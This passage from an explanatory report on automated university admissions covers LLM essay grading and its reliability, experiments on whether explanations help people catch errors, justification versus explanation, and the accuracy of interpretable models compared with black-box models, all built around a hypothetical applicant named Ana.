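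Human markers also disagree, with correlations between two people's marks ranging from 0.47 to 0.93 in earlier studies of comparable work. At Cambridge, the strongest model's correlation with the staff was 0.67, which is within that range. At the other two universities, the models' correlations were near or below the bottom of it. Corsi and colleagues had only one agreed mark for each assignment, so they could not measure how much these markers would have disagreed.

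All three models marked the weakest assignments too high and the strongest too low. Averaging their marks did not correct this because they shared the error. The models also gave more credit than human markers did for features of language, such as varied vocabulary and complex sentences. Older essay-scoring software had the same weakness, and could match human marks while rewarding length and long words. A model and a human marker can therefore give an essay the same mark for quite different reasons.

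Some irrelevant influences on a grade are harder to see in the essay. Corsi and colleagues cite research in which machine scores varied with the writer's gender, race and first language. The bias was strongest when the model correctly inferred these traits from the text. Removing names from essays would therefore not prevent it.

### Marking the same work twice

LLMs normally choose each token partly at random, so the same work can receive different marks if it is graded again. Studies measure this consistency with the intraclass correlation, which is close to 1 when nearly all the variation in marks comes from differences between students rather than from rerunning the software.

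Many results show that language models grade consistently when they mark the same work again. *Explain Your Code* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.978 across five gradings of the transcripts of 50 oral programming exams. It notes that students' scores could vary more on a second exam, with new questions and answers, than they did when the same exam was regraded. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 between two runs of the same system on 15 handwritten university exams. No student's grade changed, but both runs were more generous than the human marker, so consistent marks can still be wrong.

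A high correlation can also hide problems with individual marks. *Vision-Language Models for Criterion-Level Grading of Handwritten Examinations in Outcome-Based Education* (2026) tested three models that its researchers had adapted for grading. The correlations ranged from 0.79 to 0.87, but the models repeated the exact mark for a criterion only 36% to 50% of the time. In *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a Gemini model graded 435 geometry exams four times. The average mark moved by less than 0.1 of a point out of 40, and 412 students got the same result every time, but the other 23 passed in some runs and failed in others.

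A rationale cannot help those 23 students much. Each run could produce different reasons, and a student who failed would read about mistakes in her proof. Those mistakes may be real, but chance decided whether she passed or failed. The university could set the model to always choose the most probable token, which would remove this source of variation, but the result could still be wrong. It would be better to grade each proof several times and send it to a human marker if the result changes.

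### Whether the reasons follow the rubric

A rubric is the list of criteria that markers must apply, such as argument, evidence and grammar. An LLM can easily write a paragraph on each criterion, but it may not use those criteria when it marks. Corsi and colleagues tried 27 prompts on each model, some with the university's full rubric, some with a condensed one and some with none. Claude and Gemini came closest to human marks when the prompt contained no rubric, and GPT when it contained only the condensed one. This suggests that the models reached their marks largely without the criteria, though it doesn't prove that rubrics do harm, because the best prompt varied between universities.

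Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026), in *Inside the Scorer*, looked for the criteria inside 25 small open models, using answers from a Taiwanese test of English. The experiment went as follows:

1. They took 26 good answers and had another LLM worsen each one on a single criterion, for example by adding grammatical mistakes. Two trained raters checked the results.
2. They recorded a model's activations for the good and the worsened versions. The average difference gave a "direction" for each criterion.
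3. While the model scored an answer with bad grammar, they pushed its activations in the grammar direction and noted the change in the score. Then they did the same with the vocabulary direction.

If the model assessed grammar separately, the grammar push should have made more difference to an answer with bad grammar. Its advantage was about 2% of the effect, and none of the ten comparisons that could be reliably tested showed a detectable difference. In the longer tasks, the models represented the criteria differently, but pushing on any of them moved the score by roughly the same amount. The seven models that agreed best with human raters behaved the same way.

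The finding may not carry over to a system like GPT-6 Astra, because these were base models without the further training that commercial graders receive, and the largest had about 10 billion parameters. Huang and colleagues also suggest that the pattern may mirror the halo effect in human marking, where a good general impression raises the mark for every criterion. For Ana, the pattern would mean that a 2 for argument and a 1 for evidence could both reflect one overall impression.

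Researchers can test the stated reasons themselves in several ways. Hua, Jiao and Song (2025), in *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters*, measure how similar human and machine rationales are. *A Finetuned SpeechLLM for Joint Multi-Granular L2 Assessment and Natural-Language Rationales* (2026) takes a system that grades spoken English and compares its comments with both its own scores and human scores. This would catch a comment that praised a speaker's fluency when the fluency score was low. But a rationale could pass both checks without describing what produced the score.

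A stronger test is to delete the text that an explanation cites and see whether the score changes. *From Scoring to Explanations* (2026) does this with ratings of teaching quality, comparing the effect of removing the sentences an LLM ranks as most important with the effect of removing those SHAP picks out. For Ana's essay, the university could delete the single example mentioned in the rationale for her mark. If the mark stays at 4, the example probably did not raise it. The result needs careful interpretation, because the deletion also makes the essay shorter and less coherent, which could itself affect the mark.

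A grading system can also be built so that part of the explanation is bound to be true. Huang and colleagues describe the Duolingo English Test, which divides writing into separate skills and lets each LLM-based rating count towards only one of them. Its developers can then measure what each rating contributed to the final score, but they still cannot say exactly why the LLM gave a particular rating.

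### Checking a rationale against the essay

An LLM's rationale may not reflect how it reached a grade, but it can still contain claims about the essay that a teacher can check. Suppose the university asks the LLM to give up to 2 points each for argument, evidence and objections, with a quotation to support each judgment, and uses ordinary software to add up the points. Ana gets 2 for argument, 1 for evidence and 1 for objections. The rationale for her evidence mark describes one example as her only one, but a teacher who rereads the essay finds a second on the last page and raises the mark to 2. The teacher doesn't need to know how the LLM works to find this mistake. The extra point isn't enough to get Ana a place, but she would get one if the teacher also found that she had fully answered the main objection.

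If the claims in the model's explanation are correct and the rubric supports the points awarded, the university has a justification for the mark, whatever happened inside the network. Universities have long accepted something similar from human examiners. An examiner may form an impression of an essay first and write the comments afterwards, and a second examiner checks the mark against the essay without investigating how the first examiner arrived at it.

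However, the university should not present this justification as an account of how the LLM reached the mark. The CJEU's test requires an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied", and a plausible rationale is weak evidence of these. The university could truthfully tell Ana that an LLM marked her essay, which rubric and instructions it received, how many points it gave for each criterion, and whether a person checked the points.

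Checking one essay at a time also misses unequal treatment. Suppose two students each give one example and ignore the main objection, under a rubric that awards nothing for style. The one who writes polished English gets a 5, while the other, writing in her second language, gets a 4. Both rationales could be entirely correct, and a teacher who read either with its essay might find nothing to change. To test whether her English lowered the mark, the university would have to resubmit her essay with only the English improved and see whether the mark rises.

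## Do explanations help people understand and contest decisions?

Even an accurate account of how the university scored Ana might not help anybody. Researchers test this by showing explanations to some participants and not to others, and then measuring one or more of four outcomes:

- Understanding: can people predict what the tool would do with another applicant?
- Trust: do they believe the tool, and do they follow it?
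- Error-spotting: do they notice when the tool is wrong?
- Successful challenge: does somebody with a wrong decision get it changed?

A good result on one outcome is weak evidence about the others. Studies also need to measure trust and reliance separately, because people may say they trust a tool and then ignore it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) treats them as separate measures.

Contesting a decision also differs from seeking recourse, which means finding out how to get a better result next time. Freiesleben and colleagues point out that recourse assumes the decision was right, while contesting it starts from the possibility that it was wrong. If Ana learns from her letter only that ten more exam marks would have got her in, she has help with recourse but no reason to think anyone made a mistake.

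Most of the experiments below put participants in the position of the admissions officer, who gets advice from a tool and then decides.

### Visible weights and apartment prices

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants used a model to help them estimate apartment prices in one New York neighbourhood. In the first experiment, some had a model with two features and others a model with eight, and only half of each group could see the weights. All saw the same apartments and the same predictions, so any difference in their behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

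For each apartment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. This produced two measures:

simulation error = |model's prediction − participant's guess of that prediction|

deviation = |model's prediction − participant's own estimate|

A low simulation error shows that someone understands the model, and a low deviation shows that they follow it.

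People who could see the weights of the two-feature model predicted its output best. Those who saw all eight weights of the larger model did worst, worse even than those who saw no weights. But people who understood the model better did not rely on it more. Participants followed the two-feature model with visible weights no more closely than the eight-feature model with hidden weights. They reported slightly more confidence in the simpler model, by 0.25 on a five-point scale, but a second experiment with 750 people found no clear difference. Following the model more closely would have helped them, because it was more accurate than they were on ordinary apartments.

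The results for error-spotting were worse. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there were, so it priced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms far too high. Participants who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than those who could not. This also happened in the second and fourth experiments, but not in the third, where participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model. In the fourth, the researchers warned some participants that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms, and among them seeing the weights made no significant difference.

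The researchers suspect that the weights took up attention that people would otherwise have given to the apartment. An admissions officer could make the same mistake. Suppose an applicant has an exam mark of 95, prior college credit and an essay score of 0. Her total is 4.75 + 0 + 0.6 = 5.35, so the tool rejects her. An officer who checks the sum will find it correct, but one who looks at the record first is more likely to ask whether somebody lost the essay.

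These results don't justify hiding the weights from everyone, because an auditor with a week to study a formula can use it in ways that an officer with a minute per case cannot. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues knew which apartments the model would get wrong because they had read its weights. The experiments also tested only one type of model on one task, with participants who were not professionals.

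### Reasons attached to advice

An officer is more likely to see reasons for a single recommendation than a full set of weights. Earlier experiments had found that such reasons improved people's decisions, but Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that the AI in those experiments was much better at the task than the people were. In one experiment, people correctly classified hotel reviews as genuine or fake 51.1% of the time on their own and 74.6% of the time with the AI's help. The AI alone was right 87.0% of the time, so people would have done better to copy its answers.

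Bansal and colleagues therefore chose three tasks that people and the AI did about equally well: judging whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam. They recruited 1,626 people and ended up with about 100 in each group. One group worked alone, a second saw the AI's answer and how confident it was, and the others also saw explanations. For the reviews, the explanations highlighted words or phrases chosen by either LIME or a researcher. For the LSAT, a researcher wrote short arguments, including plausible ones for wrong answers.

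On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence reached 89%. Those who also saw LIME's highlights for that answer reached 88%, not a significant difference. Explanations also brought no significant gain over confidence scores on the other two tasks.

The average combines two opposite effects. Explanations of the AI's answer tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right, but they made people less accurate on the beer reviews and the LSAT when it was wrong. On the book reviews, however, people who saw explanations did 5% better on the AI's mistakes. Bansal and colleagues think most of those mistakes were easy to see, so participants learned to rely on the AI less.

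They also tried showing people the case for the AI's second-best answer whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their final answers were no more accurate overall.

Participants nevertheless liked the explanations. On the LSAT, 63% of those who saw these adaptive explanations found the AI's help useful, compared with 45% of those who saw only its confidence, although the two groups were about equally accurate. A university's officers could therefore say that explanations help them even if their decisions have not improved.

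The participants had one advantage that admissions officers lack, because they learned after each answer whether it was right.

### Who benefits when people follow advice more often

The experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) measured responses to correct and incorrect advice separately. Participants followed correct advice 74.6% of the time with explanations in ordinary language and 69.9% of the time without them. They overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could be due to chance. The paper warns against concluding that the explanations helped participants tell good advice from bad.

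Explanations would still increase the number of correct decisions overall, but they would not help the applicants whom the tool misjudged. Suppose a university's tool is right about 900 applicants and wrong about 100, and its officers behave exactly like these participants. Without explanations, the officers correctly follow the tool in 629 of the 900 cases and correctly overrule it in 40 of the 100. With explanations, those numbers change to 671 and 38, a total of about 40 more correct decisions.

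The effect of an explanation also depends on its format and the reader's experience with AI. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) studied when people abandon their first answer for one that an AI suggests. People without AI experience switched to a wrong suggestion most often when the explanation was written (73.3%), while people with experience did so most often when it was a bar chart (59.0%). Experience did not make people better at accepting good advice, since when they were wrong and the AI was right, those with experience switched 47.1% of the time and those without it 51.0%.

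These results are a problem for a university that wants to attach a language model's rationale to every grade, because the rationale is a written explanation that reads well, and most students and many teachers have little technical background.

Some kinds of explanation may do better. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of how people evaluate tutoring feedback with AI help, cites earlier research in which causal explanations helped participants recognise that an AI was wrong. It also reports that people question an AI's decision more when its visual and written explanations conflict.

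### What refused people ask for

Ana, unlike the officer, sees only one decision, cares deeply about it and cannot override it. *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025) is closer to her situation. It uses six written scenarios to examine how lay people judge explanations of decisions about a person's own circumstances. In one, a bank refuses Jane a loan and its chatbot tells her which factors led to the decision. The study focuses on two features that researchers commonly recommend. Contrastive explanations give the reasons the bank refused Jane instead of approving her, and selective ones give only the main reasons. The study's design shows how people receive an explanation, but not whether Jane could find a mistake in her file. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) examines the GDPR's requirements through a focus study with experts, who may want different things from an explanation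 than Jane does.

Even trained readers can find technical explanations puzzling. In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, Górski (2026) reviews research, some of it his own, in which lawyers received texts with highlights on the passages that had most influenced an AI's classification. Lawyers are used to facts, evidence and chains of argument, and they were unsure what to make of the highlights. People needed instructions before they could use explanations of this kind.

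Complaints about Parcoursup, France's national admissions platform, show more clearly what people want when they are refused. Tajouri and colleagues, drawing on a 2024 book by Allouch and Espagno-Abadie about appeals against Parcoursup decisions, report that the ministry offers technical help with the platform, but applicants wanted to know whether a particular course was a sensible choice for them. When families object that a good student deserves a place, officials reply that the system is lawful. Some parents complained that everyone hides behind the algorithm. Many applicants want to speak to the person in charge of the course, partly to learn the reasons for the decision and partly to change that person's mind.

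One student with a respectable record applied for a master's degree in notarial law. She wanted to become a notary and had done internships in the profession, but felt that nobody had taken this into account. A list of her marks and their weights would have confirmed that her internships and career plans weren't considered, but it wouldn't have addressed her complaint.

These views come from people who objected, so they may not be typical of all applicants. They do show that applicants who ask "why?" may want quite different things.

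### Explanation and justification

Even an accurate explanation of the decision to refuse Ana does not justify it. The weights may be wrong, or the reader who gave the essay a 4 may have misapplied the marking criteria.

Tajouri and colleagues build a framework around this distinction. In their terms, an explanation succeeds if the recipient understands what happened, while a justification succeeds if the recipient can accept the reasons for the decision, even if it went against them. The framework combines four models of reasoning from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas with the legal theorist Chaïm Perelman's idea that an argument must persuade a particular audience. The table applies the four models to Ana's case.

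| Model | As an explanation | As a justification |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | The tool added 3.9, 1.6 and 0 | The scores predict first-year grades well |
| Norm-oriented | The designers left out sex and race because the law required it | The same rule applied to every applicant |
| Expressive | The committee gave exams a large weight because it values academic preparation | The university, like Ana, believes in rewarding hard work |
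| Communicative | Staff answer her questions until she understands the score | She and the staff argue about whether credit should count for someone from her school |

The two columns do not always match. A university may justify its tool by a norm that nobody had in mind when designing it, which can be reasonable. But it can also give a technical answer to somebody disputing a norm, as French officials did when they described the matching algorithm to families who thought the result unfair. Tajouri and colleagues consider the communicative model the most promising for sensitive decisions, but accept that French universities lack the staff for it.

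A weakness of the framework is that it ties success to the recipient's acceptance. Participants in Bansal and colleagues' study accepted many arguments for wrong answers. Tajouri and colleagues ask for reasoned acceptance, a higher standard than persuasion, but a university that monitored only how many applicants stopped complaining could not tell the two apart.

### The case for "justifiable" AI

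Górski takes the distinction further, using credit scoring as his example. He argues that developers devised technical explanations for their own needs, such as finding bugs, and that these give consumers little they can act on. Telling a loan applicant that income has half the weight in scoring across all customers may mislead her if her credit history decided her own case. Górski calls it a "regulatory fiction" when a lender complies with the law on paper by sending such figures but leaves the applicant no better able to protect her interests.

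Górski compares the lender to a judge. A judgment sets out the facts, the relevant law and an argument that connects them to the result. Nobody expects it to describe the judge's brain activity or passing moods. A Polish court that relies on an expert's opinion must do more than report that the expert has decided, even though courts rarely depart from such opinions. Górski thinks a bank that relies on a credit score should meet the same standard. Its letter should combine the facts of the case, the legal and contractual rules and the reasoning, in a form that lets the customer respond.

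For this reason Górski reads the right to explanation broadly, to include a justification. The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive partly supports him. When a credit assessment involves automated processing, the directive entitles consumers to an explanation of the processing's logic, its significance and its effects on the decision. But a duty to explain effects is less demanding than a duty to defend the criteria. Górski's paper is a legal argument, and he has not tested whether customers who receive justifications challenge decisions more successfully.

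He suggests that language models could eventually draft these justifications from the case file and the output of technical methods, with fixed rules as a check, but he acknowledges that such models make things up. The experiments are another reason for caution, because a fluent argument for a wrong decision may persuade both the customer and the bank employee who is supposed to review it.

### Whether a justification is enough

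A person who receives only a justification for a decision cannot tell whether the stated reasons had anything to do with it. Tajouri and colleagues recognise this problem and imagine a company whose software rejects job applicants from outside one affluent neighbourhood. The company says it hires locally to support the community, but its real aim may be to exclude poorer or more ethnically diverse areas. A rejected candidate who knew only the stated reason would have to argue about the value of local hiring. If she learned that the filter accepted people from the far side of the neighbourhood and rejected people who lived closer to the office, she could show that the reason was a pretext.

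In their French case, the rules forbid universities to select master's students by grades, but the director of one law programme said that selection in practice depends on them. The admissions platform records a refused applicant's level as "satisfactory" and that of admitted applicants as "excellent", which is supposed to justify the refusal. An applicant who believes this explanation will try to prove that her level is excellent. She would do better to argue that the programme broke the rules, but she can do so only if she knows how it chose students.

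Górski's comparison with judges does not solve this problem. Written reasons work in court because both sides have seen the evidence and a higher court can overturn a judgment that its reasons do not support. Ana has neither protection unless the university shows her the record and agrees to reconsider if its stated reason is false. Access to the model would also let her test that reason. For example, if a bank says it refused a customer because of low income, but its model still refuses the same customer with twice the income, income alone did not decide the case.

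Given this objection, a justification can't replace an explanation, but a technical explanation isn't enough on its own, as England's A-level students found in 2020.

In practice, the two sides are closer than Górski's title suggests. He endorses European guidance that an organisation should say which data it used, why they are relevant, how it built the profile and how it used the profile in the decision. Much of that is an explanation of what the organisation did. He is probably right that formulas and weights mean nothing to most borrowers when the model is complex. But the claim is too strong for a sum of three items, such as the one in Ana's letter, because she needed the weights to see that one more essay mark would not have been enough.

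Huang and Grote sensibly separate justifying a model from challenging an individual decision. To justify a model, developers and institutions have to show that it is reliable and fair as a whole, experts check this, and the public is entitled to be told that they have done so. To challenge a decision, the affected person has to find the error, so she needs information that a lay person can use. On this view, the university should defend the weight given to prior credit to its committee and in public, and give Ana her own record. But she should also be able to dispute the weight, because objecting to a rule that rewards courses her school never offered takes no statistical training, unlike checking a model's error rate.

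### Features that helped, and the missing evidence on appeals

The experiments support some design choices better than others.

| Feature | Understanding | Trust or reliance | Error-spotting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two visible weights | Improved | No more reliance | Worse in three of four experiments |
| Eight visible weights | Worse than with hidden weights | Less reliance in two experiments | Worse than with hidden weights in two experiments |
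| Warning about an unusual case | Not measured | Less reliance on a wrong prediction | Improved |
| Own estimate before seeing the model | Not measured | Not tested separately | Possibly improved |
| Highlights or written reasons | Not measured | More acceptance of advice, right or wrong | Usually no better, sometimes worse |

The feature that helps people understand a model thus differs from the one that helps them catch its mistakes. The easiest improvements for officers are to flag unusual records and to have officers form a view of the file before seeing the score. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also suggest hiding the model's workings until the user asks for them. That could suit an officer's screen, but it doesn't justify leaving the workings out of Ana's letter.

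The table has no column for successful challenges because none of these experiments followed a wrongly refused person through an appeal. Official figures do not show whether explanations help challenges succeed either. Tajouri and colleagues report how many French applicants appeal each year, but not how many succeed. Texas publishes how many rescored answers gained marks, but those requests did not depend on any explanation of the original score. Freiesleben and colleagues expect people to settle most disputes by negotiating with the organisation, so court cases are a poor guide too.

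A university could collect the evidence itself. Suppose it refuses 2,000 applicants and sends a two-line notice to a random half and a full letter, with the recorded details and a way to respond, to the other half. Staff then recheck every file and find 20 wrong refusals in each group. The results might look like this:

| | Two-line notice | Full letter |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals | 100 | 60 |
| Wrong refusals corrected on appeal | 4 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
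| Share of appeals that succeed | 4% | 23% |

In this invented example, the full letter reduces the number of appeals. An administrator might welcome that, and a critic might take it as a sign that the letter discourages people, but the number of appeals doesn't show whether the letter worked. The second row does show this, but the university can fill it in only if it also rechecks the files of people who did not appeal. The university should correct all 40 mistakes in any case.

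It should also break the results down by family background. Tajouri and colleagues link French appeals particularly to strong students whose parents are well educated and follow their children's studies closely. If only such families can use the full letter, it could lead to more corrected mistakes and still widen the gap between applicants.

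## How much accuracy does an interpretable model cost?

A university with an interpretable model does not need a separate method to explain its decisions. Ana's formula shows exactly how the office scored her because the formula is the model. Many organisations still buy black-box models, usually because they expect fewer mistakes, and they are sometimes right. The difference in accuracy depends on the type of data, the models being compared, and how simple a model has to be to count as interpretable.

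### Rudin's case against black boxes

The best-known argument for interpretable models comes from Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University. In outline, Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues as follows:

1. A post-hoc explanation cannot match a black-box model completely. If it did, people could use the explanation and throw the black box away.
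2. The explanation is therefore wrong in some cases. If it agrees with the model on 90% of applicants, it misdescribes the other 10%, and an applicant cannot tell whether she is one of them.
3. When the data are structured and the features are meaningful, as exam marks are, interpretable models often predict about as well as black boxes.
4. Organisations that make high-stakes decisions should therefore prefer interpretable models.

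The first step applies better to surrogates than to other explanations. A counterfactual is a narrower claim, and it can be exactly true even though it leaves out most of what the model does. The third step matters more, because a black box with imperfect explanations could still be the better choice if the interpretable alternative made many more mistakes.

Rudin supports the third step partly from experience. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team gained more by reading its models to find faults in the data, then correcting them. In a 2018 credit-scoring competition run by FICO, the organisers told entrants to build a black box and then explain it. Interpretable models did just as well on the data, and one won a prize.

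She also argues that complicated tools cause mistakes of their own. COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores the risk of reoffending, needs more than 130 items of information. If clerks enter 1% of items wrongly, the chance of at least one error in a person's record is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or 73%. With Ana's three items, the chance is 3%. People also find it harder to combine a black box's output with facts it leaves out. If Ana was ill before her exam, an officer who knows the formula can see that it leaves out illness and decide how many marks to allow for it.

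### Three rules against COMPAS

Rudin's main example is a model that predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years:

- If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three earlier offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three earlier offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

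A program called CORELS learns short lists of if-then rules from data. In *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017) tested it on 6,907 people in Broward County, Florida, who had received COMPAS scores. They split the records into ten parts and tested CORELS on each part after training it on the other nine. Its rule lists were right 66.5% of the time on average, compared with 66.0% for COMPAS, counting a medium or high score as a prediction of a new charge. The difference is much smaller than the variation between the ten parts.

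This is good evidence that COMPAS's secrecy and long questionnaire did not make it more accurate in Broward County. It is weaker evidence about complexity, because experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin thinks it would count as interpretable if its owner published it. The rule lists were also trained on data from people in the same county, an advantage COMPAS may not have had. Angelino and colleagues tested complexity better by comparing the rule lists with several standard algorithms, including random forests, which combine many decision trees. They found no statistically significant difference in accuracy. But all these models were wrong about a third of the time, so the data may have contained little for a complex model to find.

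The rule lists were no fairer than COMPAS. Both wrongly predicted reoffending much more often for black defendants than for white ones. Angelino and colleagues claim only that people can debate a model's fairness more easily when they can see the model.

### Points tables, short trees and additive models

A points table gives whole-number points for each feature and adds them up. The office can turn Ana's formula into a points table by multiplying everything by 20. Each exam mark is then worth 1 point, each essay mark 8, and prior credit 12, with an offer at 120 points. Ana has 78 + 32 + 0 = 110. People have written such tables by hand since at least 1928, when a table for predicting parole violations counted being a recent immigrant against prisoners. Anyone who read the table could see that rule, but this did not make the rule justified.

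Software can now choose the points in a scoring table. One program that Rudin describes limits the points to whole numbers from −10 to 10 and searches for the table that best balances accuracy against the number of features. She reports that rounding the weights of an ordinary statistical model tends to give less accurate tables.

A rule list is a decision tree with a single main line. Older software adds questions one at a time and never reconsiders them, so it may use 200 conditions where five would do. CORELS instead looks for the list that minimises

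share of wrong predictions + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, an extra rule must reduce the error rate by at least one percentage point to be included. CORELS can also prove that no better list can be built from the rules it was given, but only for its training data.

Additive models allow more detail. Their general form is

g(expected outcome) = β₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here β₀ is a starting value, fᵢ is a curve showing what each value of feature i adds, and fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of features. The function g puts the outcome on a suitable scale, for instance by converting a probability into log-odds. Ana's formula is the simplest case, with only straight lines for curves and no pair terms. The changed rule, under which prior credit helps only applicants with a strong essay, needs a pair term.

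The explainable boosting machine (EBM), from Microsoft Research, is the best-known modern version. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (Liyanage and Thayasivam, 2025) describes how it learns. The software cycles through the features many times, each time fitting a small tree on one feature to the remaining errors. It then averages several models trained on different samples. The result is a lookup table for each feature and each selected pair, so the contributions to an applicant's score are exact. An EBM can still miss a pattern that depends on three or more features together, unless its developers add terms that are much harder to plot.

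### Many models with nearly the same accuracy

Rudin also offers a theoretical reason to expect accurate simple models. It concerns the Rashomon set, named after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events. The set contains every model h that does nearly as well as the best one:

error(h) ≤ (1 + ε) × error(best model)

If the best model gets 10% of cases wrong and ε is 0.05, the set contains all models that get at most 10.5% wrong.

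A limited amount of data cannot identify a single correct model. Rudin argues that when many varied models fit the data about equally well, a simple model probably does too, because some of the varied models are likely to be close to a simple function. Similar accuracy across very different algorithms is a practical sign that many such models exist. This makes a simple, accurate model more likely but does not guarantee one, and someone still has to find it.

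Having so many good models also has a drawback, the predictive multiplicity mentioned earlier. Two models that are each wrong about 100 of 1,000 applicants may disagree about as many as 200 of them if they make different mistakes.

In seven of the ten Florida rounds, for example, CORELS produced a list much like the one above. In the other three, it produced a similar list with an extra rule predicting reoffending for people aged 23 to 25 with two or three earlier offences. The prediction for a 24-year-old with two earlier offences therefore depended on which tenth of the records the researchers had set aside. Black-box models have the same problem, but a reader can find the disagreement between two short lists in a minute.

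An institution can use this freedom to pick a better model. Liyanage and Thayasivam trained an EBM to predict high incomes, then searched for settings that also reduced the difference between its predictions for men and women. Sex fell from the fourth most important feature to the tenth, with almost no loss of accuracy. However, other features could still act as proxies for sex.

Simplicity alone is a poor basis for choosing a model. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2020) found that equally accurate additive models can contradict each other, and that models with very few features can miss patterns and treat rare groups unfairly. If a university drops a feature because it affects only 2% of applicants, its model may become much less accurate for those applicants even though overall accuracy barely changes.

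### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

Rudin wrote before the current generation of neural networks for tables. Developers pretrain these networks on many tables, often artificial ones. A university would then give the network data on past applicants and their results, along with data on new applicants, and it would predict the new applicants' results without further training. Boosted trees, an older alternative, add up the outputs of many small decision trees, each built to correct the errors of those before it. LightGBM and XGBoost are popular programs for building them.

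The most useful comparison is *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025), a continuously updated ranking of models on 51 datasets chosen by hand from 1,053. It uses Elo ratings, as in chess, so a model rated 400 points above another should beat it on about 91% of datasets. The table gives figures from October 2026, as reported in *TabAbax* (2026). Classification means predicting a category, such as pass or fail, and regression means predicting a number, such as an average grade. The last column shows how much lower the error of the best model on each dataset was than the listed model's, on average.

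| Model | Elo, all datasets | Elo, classification | Elo, regression | Best model's error is lower by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (neural) | 1,957 | 1,920 | 2,395 | 4.4% |
| LightGBM | 1,411 | 1,416 | 1,515 | 17.1% |
| XGBoost | 1,359 | 1,365 | 1,444 | 17.8% |
| EBM | 1,254 | 1,302 | 1,150 | 20.6% |
| Linear model | 988 | 1,070 | 435 | 33.8% |

By these ratings, LightGBM should beat an EBM on about 71% of datasets, and Kumo-Tabular should beat it on about 98%. Every model except Kumo-Tabular is rated in its best form, a combination of several tuned versions, which makes even an EBM harder to interpret. With default settings, the EBM performs about as well as LightGBM and XGBoost.

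Boosted trees often beat EBMs, but usually by little. Elo ratings reflect how often a model wins, not by how much. A common way to measure the gap is to compare AUCs, where AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. In *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026), the average AUC on 24 real datasets was 0.9094 for LightGBM and 0.9080 for EBMs, with XGBoost almost level with the EBMs. In admissions, a gap of 0.0014 would mean that out of 10,000 pairs of one student who would succeed and one who would not, LightGBM ranks 14 more pairs correctly.

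The newer networks have a larger lead. *TabTune* (2025), which presents software for using them, reports that they are typically 2 to 4 percentage points more accurate than boosted trees. That would mean 20 to 40 more correct predictions per 1,000 applicants, which is hard to dismiss when each prediction affects someone's future. Rudin's claim that there is often no significant difference, which holds up well for the black boxes of 2018, therefore holds up less well for the best ones of 2026.

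Results also vary with the data. EBMs do worst against boosted trees on TabArena's 13 regression datasets, but in *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026), EBMs with four well-chosen pair terms ranked above XGBoost on a different collection of regression data. The researchers used neural table models to choose the pairs, so better black boxes may also lead to better interpretable models.

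*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods with each other on 216 datasets. EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data, performed best on regression tasks. On classification tasks, no method was reliably best, and a dataset's properties did not predict which method would do best. A university that wants to predict which students will pass therefore has to try several methods on its own records.

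It should also test them on a later year's students. Applicants change when schools alter their courses or exams, and Erickson and colleagues left out data in which cases change over time. *TabAbax* warns that mislabelled or outdated past cases can make the neural models' predictions worse without any visible sign.

Interpretable models also take more work to build. Rudin accepts that they need skilled analysts and people who know the field, and Billa and colleagues found that methods designed to keep models small take much longer to train. Computing time is rarely a serious obstacle, since Liyanage and Thayasivam trained an EBM on standard US income data in about four minutes. It is probably harder to find staff who can question the model's curves.

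### Essays and other free text

These figures don't apply to the marking of Ana's essay. A points system would work poorly on a table with one column per word, because the 300th word of an essay, unlike an exam mark, doesn't mean anything by itself.

One approach is to turn the text into named features first. The New York grid data included free-text repair records, and Rudin's team got its best predictions from small models with features it had built and refined by hand. For an essay, the features might be spelling mistakes, the number of relevant examples and whether the writer answers the main objection. Software can count spelling mistakes and list the ones it found. A word count is just as easy to understand, but using it to score essays would reward padding.

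A person or a model has to judge the most important features, such as the quality of the argument. If a language model does this, the university can publish a clear formula whose largest term comes from a black box. Ana's original formula had a similar gap, since it didn't include the reason the human reader gave her essay a 4. Keeping the rest of the formula simple is still worthwhile, because Ana can see that an essay mark of 6 would have got her a place, so it's worth asking somebody to read the essay again.

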